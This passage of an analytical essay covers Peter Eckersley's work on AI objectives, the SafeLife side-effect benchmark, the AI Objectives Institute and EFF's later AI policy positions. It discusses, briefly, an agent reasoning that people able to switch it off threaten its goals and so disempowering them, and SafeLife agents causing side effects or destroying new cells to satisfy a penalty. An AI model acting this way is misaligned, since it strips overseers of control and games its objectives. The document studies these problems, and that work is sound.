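The three rankings show how this happens. If an option gets 2 points for coming first, 1 for second and 0 for last, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C rises to 34%, with 33% for each of the others, the average scores are 1.01 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.99 for C. The agent's preferences no longer form a cycle, but it now always chooses A over C, even though it is 66% sure that C is better.

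Eckersley had part of an answer, because he had already rejected weighting theories by probability as a way out of the impossibility theorems. He presumably didn't count an averaging agent as uncertain in the sense he meant. But then the protection comes more from the agent's decision rule, such as stopping to ask, than from its uncertainty. An averaging agent does have one reason to keep people around, since they can help it find out which objective is right, but that reason lasts only until it has learned enough.

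The exception in the second conjecture is also very wide. Staying switched on helps an agent achieve nearly any objective, so people who can switch it off threaten nearly any objective it might have. Read literally, the conjecture allows the agent to disempower the people who are supposed to control it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quoted the paper at length in *On Controllability of AI*, a survey arguing that advanced AI can't be fully controlled (Yampolskiy 2020). Eckersley was more hopeful, and thought designers could accommodate the impossibility theorems if their systems held back where principles conflict.

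### The Partnership on AI and SafeLife

Eckersley left his post at EFF to become the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. According to the Partnership, he kept a fellowship at EFF. In 2019 the Partnership published a report on the risk-assessment tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. The report set out ten requirements for using them and found that most were unmet. Chouldechova's fairness result was about the same kind of tool.

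The notebook had listed eleven safety problems with almost no tests for them. At the Partnership, Eckersley helped build a test for side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) based the test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce complicated patterns, and a small disturbance can spread a long way.

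In SafeLife an agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Disturbing green patterns doesn't change the score, and SafeLife tests whether the agent will leave them alone. Penalising damage to green cells directly would defeat the purpose of the test, because outside a game there are far more possible side effects than anyone could list.

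Wainwright and Eckersley measured the damage by running the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent had finished and recording how often each square held a green cell. They did the same for a copy of the board on which the agent had never acted. The score is the "earth mover" distance between the two patterns, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the score, which is about 0.2 for one square and approaches 1 for long distances. Creating or destroying a cell adds 1. Because the patterns are averaged over many steps, a region that would have changed chaotically anyway adds little to the score.

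Building this kind of comparison into training is harder. If the agent must keep the board as it was at the start, it is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. If training instead compares each action with doing nothing from then on, a self-driving car might stop steering because that would count as the least disruptive choice.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents to collect points. The agents became competent within two million steps, but they weren't safe. Side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals, then stopped falling while the agents kept improving at the game. In some levels an agent could reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through chaotic yellow ones that would grow back, and an agent maximising points would take the green route because it was far easier.

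They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. A moderate penalty helped somewhat, while larger ones made the agents do almost nothing. On boards where new cells appeared at random, the penalty backfired because agents destroyed the new growth to restore the board. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife to test a subtler penalty, based on how much the agent changed its ability to pursue another goal. With one randomly generated extra goal, agents could still finish their tasks while avoiding many of the side effects.

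### The AI Objectives Institute

After the Partnership, Eckersley was a visiting senior fellow at OpenAI and studied overconfidence in large language models. He then founded the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) with Brittney Gallagher and became its chief scientist. He described AOI in *About Peter Eckersley* as a non-profit for work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism".

AOI started from the idea that markets and bureaucracies resemble AI systems, because they too optimise for targets that leave out things people care about. A factory that pays nothing for polluting a river will pollute it, much as a SafeLife agent disrupts green cells that are worth no points.

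One critic on the forum LessWrong, who had been assessing organisations for funding, wrote that AOI wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to impose a political agenda. Eckersley replied that the group was "trying quite hard" to avoid having one and wanted input from people with different politics. He conceded that AOI's first public statements had put too much weight on market failure. He wrote that taxes, regulation and product labels can also backfire when people game whatever the rule measures, which he saw as closely analogous to failures in AI safety. He thought left and right disagree partly because they guess differently about which kind of failure is more likely. The critic answered that if AOI had no political agenda, its communications were misleading. That complaint was fair at least about the wording, since Eckersley's own description of AOI included the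 phrase "transformations of capitalism".

Another reader raised a more basic objection, that a market has no source code in which someone could change the objective. A market is many people pursuing their own interests, and bad outcomes come from how those interests interact. This limits the comparison. A carbon tax does change what companies find profitable, but economists had been analysing missing incentives of this kind for about a century, so AOI needed to show that ideas from AI added something.

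Eckersley died before AOI published its white paper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, in February 2023. In March 2023, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the AI entrepreneur Deger Turan had taken over as leader (IAPP 2023). It was summarising *A privacy hero's final wish*, a WIRED article by Andy Greenberg about the institute's efforts to carry out Eckersley's plans (Greenberg 2023). Colleen McKenzie later became executive director.

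AOI has worked on several prototypes, including a journaling aid and a tool that helps readians

 judge the source and intent of what they see online. Its best-documented project is Talk to the City, which summarises what large groups of people think. According to AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), an organiser asks people an open question, such as what a union's priorities should be, and uploads the answers. A language model, GPT-4 by default, extracts individual claims, sorts them into topics and subtopics, and suggests why groups disagree. Readers can click through from each claim to the quotations behind it. A report on about a hundred paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10.

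AOI tested the tool on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. The model extracted 529 claims. Reviewers removed 26 of these (4.91%) or flagged them as inaccurate or misfiled. After corrections, they had to remove 15 (2.84%). The interviewer judged the topics sensible, but the model used the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. These are decent results for a cheap tool, but they give little information about what the model missed, and AOI was still comparing it with older methods of text analysis.

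The tool keeps disagreements visible without forcing them into one ranking, which fits Eckersley's view of objectives. It doesn't count votes or let participants answer each other, and it depends on organisers surveying a representative group. In its entry on PL Network, a directory of technology organisations, AOI says it has deployed the tool with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the Mina Foundation and American activist groups, among others.

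AOI received its American non-profit status in 2024, according to *Ai Objectives Institute*, its page on a donation site, which still describes its subject as AI, markets and bureaucracies. Allegra Cohen, who previously worked at DARPA, is programme director for Talk to the City, according to Aspen Digital's *Allegra Cohen*. The institute was still active in early 2026, though not very visible. Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter* lists one issue from June 2025 and the next from February 2026.

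## EFF's position on AI since Eckersley left

In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few sentences into paragraphs of believable text. OpenAI released a smaller version but held back the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to spread disinformation. In March, EFF criticized OpenAI's process but took no position on whether it should have released the full model. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while academics could not, and had published only a bullet-point list of risks. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. EFF wanted the public to learn what such models can do, rather than hear "existential fear-mongering about vague threats".

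OpenAI had compared its decision to responsible disclosure, in which security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the maker fixes it. EFF thought the comparison failed because the weakness was in society, where nobody could issue a fix, and people could only prepare for convincing machine-written text if they knew about it. EFF asked OpenAI at least to give academics the full model, and to consult outsiders before making such decisions. This was still close to Eckersley's thinking. The 2018 report on malicious use, which he co-wrote, had proposed looking into risk assessments before publication, and EFF now complained that OpenAI had published no rigorous assessment of that kind.

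### Regulating uses, not models

By 2023, ChatGPT had gotten legislators interested in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). EFF gave them seven questions to ask about any proposed law. Several were practical, such as whether the law would work. A watermark on AI-generated pictures, for example, might prevent honest mistakes, but a serious fraudster can crop it out. Others were about priorities, such as whether a harm was documented or speculative, and whether a bill would draw attention away from predictive policing, face recognition and biased decisions in housing and hiring, which researchers had been warning about for over a decade.

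EFF was blunter that July in *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page brief for Congress that rejected "the notion that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe". EFF wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as automated decisions in employment, and to pass a general privacy law. It opposed limits on computing power, which it thought nearly impossible to enforce. It also opposed a commission to license AI developers, because large companies could get licences far more easily than small ones.

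EFF's clearest break with Eckersley is the brief's claim that "there is no inherent danger to open source AI". In 2016 he wanted some assurance about how AI programs would behave before anyone shared them openly. EFF argued that open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and keep expertise from collecting in a few corporations. Those are real benefits, but they don't address his worry about what a copied program might do once nobody could recall it.

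On copyright, EFF argued that training a model on other people's pictures is very likely fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. No American court had yet ruled on generative AI. EFF compared training to building a search engine, which also copies works in order to analyse them, and noted that some image models keep less than one byte per picture. A model that small can't hold a copy of every picture, though it could hold copies of some, particularly those that appear many times in the training data.

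EFF also warned that making developers pay even a fraction of a penny per image would "completely block AI development". But at a tenth of a cent each, five billion images would cost $5 million, enough to stop a university group but not a large company. This supports EFF's concern about competition more than its claim of a complete block. In 2025, when the government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, EFF again objected that licensing fees would protect the biggest technology and media companies and leave out the artists they were meant to help. EFF had earlier pointed to union bargaining as a better way to protect pay, citing the Writers Guild's proposal that a film script written by AI should have no credited author and therefore no copyright.

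### Decisions about people and the fight over state laws

The same 2025 comments also covered government agencies that buy software to make decisions about people. EFF cited reports that the Department of Government Efficiency planned to use AI to evaluate federal workers and help decide who kept their jobs. It wanted agencies to publish their plans and take public comments before using such tools, as federal law already requires for many rules. EFF called the tools "ineffective nonsense machines" at best. That is now a poor description of AI in general, but accuracy was only part of the complaint. Even if a program is accurate, a worker who can't find out why it recommended dismissal can't contest the recommendation.

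This work continued through 2026. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) covers landlords, employers, courts, insurers and police. In June, Matthew Guariglia, a senior policy analyst at EFF, told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*).

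EFF has also defended states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. EFF strongly opposed it, arguing that Congress reacts slowly and that the ban would leave nobody able to respond to new harms. It cited a Colorado law that lets people see how companies use AI in important decisions about them, which AI companies were lobbying to delay and weaken. EFF called the law "far from perfect" and wrote that it supported some state bills and opposed others. In an undated letter, EFF made the same objection to putting a ban in the annual defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order.

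### Catastrophic risk and the frontier-safety bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut their models down. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster. On 26 March 2024 EFF (2024) told the state senate that it would support the bill "if amended" to focus on CalCompute, so in practice EFF supported the public cluster and not the safety rules.

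EFF objected mostly to how the bill was drafted. The bill's definition of a "safety incident" included a model carrying out a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" on its own, but the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". EFF feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply. It agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems, but thought criminal penalties for a wrong prediction were harsh. The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to keep records about their customers for seven years, which raised privacy problems, and it might have given officials power to have lawful models shut down.

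EFF borrowed another argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email can look like an ordinary one, with the harmful part on the web page it links to. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. This is a strong objection to making developers responsible for every misuse. It is weaker where the answer itself is dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, or where the model acts without a user asking it to.

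Supporters of the bill disputed that its requirements were burdensome. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called them "not onerous" and noted that they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all small developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the things the bill's opponents got wrong. Perjury normally means stating something one knows to be false, so if that was the criminal penalty EFF had in mind, an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have been a crime.

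The deeper disagreement is about evidence. EFF wrote that concentrating on catastrophe "pulls attention away" from harms already happening, but gave no evidence that legislators would otherwise have spent the time on those harms. Prioritizing documented harms is sensible when people can correct mistakes afterwards, but it is a poor rule for a disaster that can happen only once, because the documentation comes too late. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to a later California Assembly analysis.

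By 2025, a California state working group had found that evidence for two dangers had grown within months: models helping novices make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and people losing control of AI. The California Senate quoted the group in a release on SB 53, the state's next frontier-safety bill. EFF's 2024 letter addressed one version of one bill and doesn't show what EFF thought of SB 53 or of New York's similar RAISE Act.

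EFF returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom issued an order to pursue independent safety audits and advance an emergency "kill switch" for AI (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026) welcomed the order as a chance for a needed public discussion. But they wrote that the most immediate concerns were not "sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" and turned to biased decisions in employment. EFF therefore gives catastrophic risk low priority, but has not said how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

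### Government control of releases in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system by executive order for testing new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order contains no licensing requirement or government veto. That month the administration also used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, saying people could use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic temporarily shut the models down altogether.

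On 18 June, EFF objected that the controls applied to one company, already in a dispute with the government, while rival models with similar abilities faced only the voluntary system. It said they also kept the best tools from security teams who wanted to fix flaws before attackers found them. EFF cited its 1990s lawsuit against export controls on encryption software. That case helped establish that publishing code is speech under the First Amendment. But EFF conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations".

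The episode supports EFF's long-standing warning about licensing. In 2023 EFF compared a regulator with power over generative AI to a government controlling the printing press, and three years later officials were deciding who could use particular models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called the administration's control over releases "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". EFF's claim about the technology is harder to assess. It wrote that finding software flaws was "hardly a new feat" for a language model and that competitors were closing the gap, but it offered no measurements of its own, although it had built the notebook to track this kind of progress. If many models are becoming equally good at hacking, that is a reason to treat them alike, which could mean rules for all of them.

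That August, EFF also opposed a Federal Trade Commission proposal for a policy on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

### Google, Anthropic and the military

Military AI offers the closest comparison with Eckersley's time. EFF had cautiously welcomed Google's 2018 promise not to build AI weapons. In 2025 Google dropped that promise and its limits on surveillance, writing that democracies should lead in AI. EFF replied that this was little comfort to people whom a faulty system might target, whichever state ran it, and that "AI cannot be accountable for its actions". It described weapons that decide when to fire and programs that compile lists of targets from intercepted messages. Eckersley's white paper had explained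 how such systems could go wrong, whereas EFF now wrote only that the technology was "prone to mistakes".

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in January 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and had said from the start that it did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes such weapons as able to identify and fire on targets without human input. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, the Pentagon ended the contract and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which bars military contractors from using its products on government work. Reports quoted in Briefly's *Tech Companies Shouldn't Be Bullied Into Doing Surveillance* say the label is usually reserved for companies that do business with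 countries such as China.

EFF joined court briefs on Anthropic's side and wrote far more about the surveillance than about the weapons. In its March post on the case, EFF gave the example of an agency buying data that showed someone had visited a mosque's website, followed its social media accounts and been nearby during services. EFF warned that AI could combine this data to infer the person's religion. Eckersley had raised a similar concern in 2015, when he objected to machines searching people's email before a judge approved it.

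The briefs made two First Amendment arguments. The first was that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The second was that building a language model involves choices about expression, so forcing a company to remove its safeguards forces it to say something different. In September a federal judge accepted the first argument and left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech. EFF (2026) applauded the decision.

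The second argument could also make safety laws harder to pass. If removing a safeguard is compelled speech, a developer might argue that a law requiring one is too. Limits on the government's own use of AI don't raise this problem, and EFF wanted those limits most. EFF wrote in March that Congress and the courts should protect privacy, so that it doesn't depend on "the whims of CEOs". The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate blocked it.

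### The two periods compared

| Question | 2015 to 2018 | 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Fooled or hacked weapons and accidental war in the 2018 white paper; biased public algorithms in a separate post | Surveillance, biased decisions and corporate dominance in the 2023 guidance; government retaliation in 2026 |
| How far do future abilities matter? | The notebook was to show EFF what to engage with "on legal, political, and technical safety fronts" | EFF warned in 2023 against neglecting current harms because of "rich-guy hype" |
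| Who is the audience? | Security researchers in 2016; technology companies and military planners in 2018 | OpenAI in 2019; after that, mainly lawmakers and courts |
| What technical work did EFF do? | The notebook and Eckersley's research on objectives | Policy analysis, in letters, testimony and court briefs |
| What remedy does it prefer? | "Precautions, Not Prohibitions" for hacking tools; research and international agreements for weapons | Privacy law, rules for particular uses, and lawsuits |

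The contrast is smaller than it looks in the table, because EFF treated AI safety as experimental even in the earlier period, and some of the most speculative ideas were Eckersley's own. EFF distrusted unaccountable power in both periods. In 2018 it demanded outside oversight of Google, and in 2026 it objected to leaving privacy to company bosses.

*Help EFF Cut the AI Hype* (Jue, 2026) credits EFF's "technologists, activists, and attorneys" with cutting through exaggerated claims, so technical staff still contribute. The notebook had arguably served the same purpose by giving people scores to check claims against. The later documents mostly warn about hype without providing that kind of evidence.

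EFF doesn't describe any of this as a change of course, so the causes can only be inferred. Eckersley's departure explains much of the change, but it can't explain why updates to the notebook stopped, since he was still at EFF then. The small grant is a likelier cause of that.

By 2023, generative AI had led lawmakers to discuss licences for models and payment for training data. EFF had decades of experience with similar fights over encryption and copyright, and in a 2016 piece that Eckersley co-wrote, it had preferred precautions to government intervention, so its later opposition to licensing is not surprising. But EFF complained about "existential fear-mongering" more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't have prompted that complaint.

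The most likely explanation is that EFF lost the main author of its work on future risks shortly before AI became a large part of its usual work on speech, privacy and copyright. But its older commitments in those areas did not require it to tell Congress that open AI carries no inherent danger, since Eckersley shared many of them and still wanted conditions.
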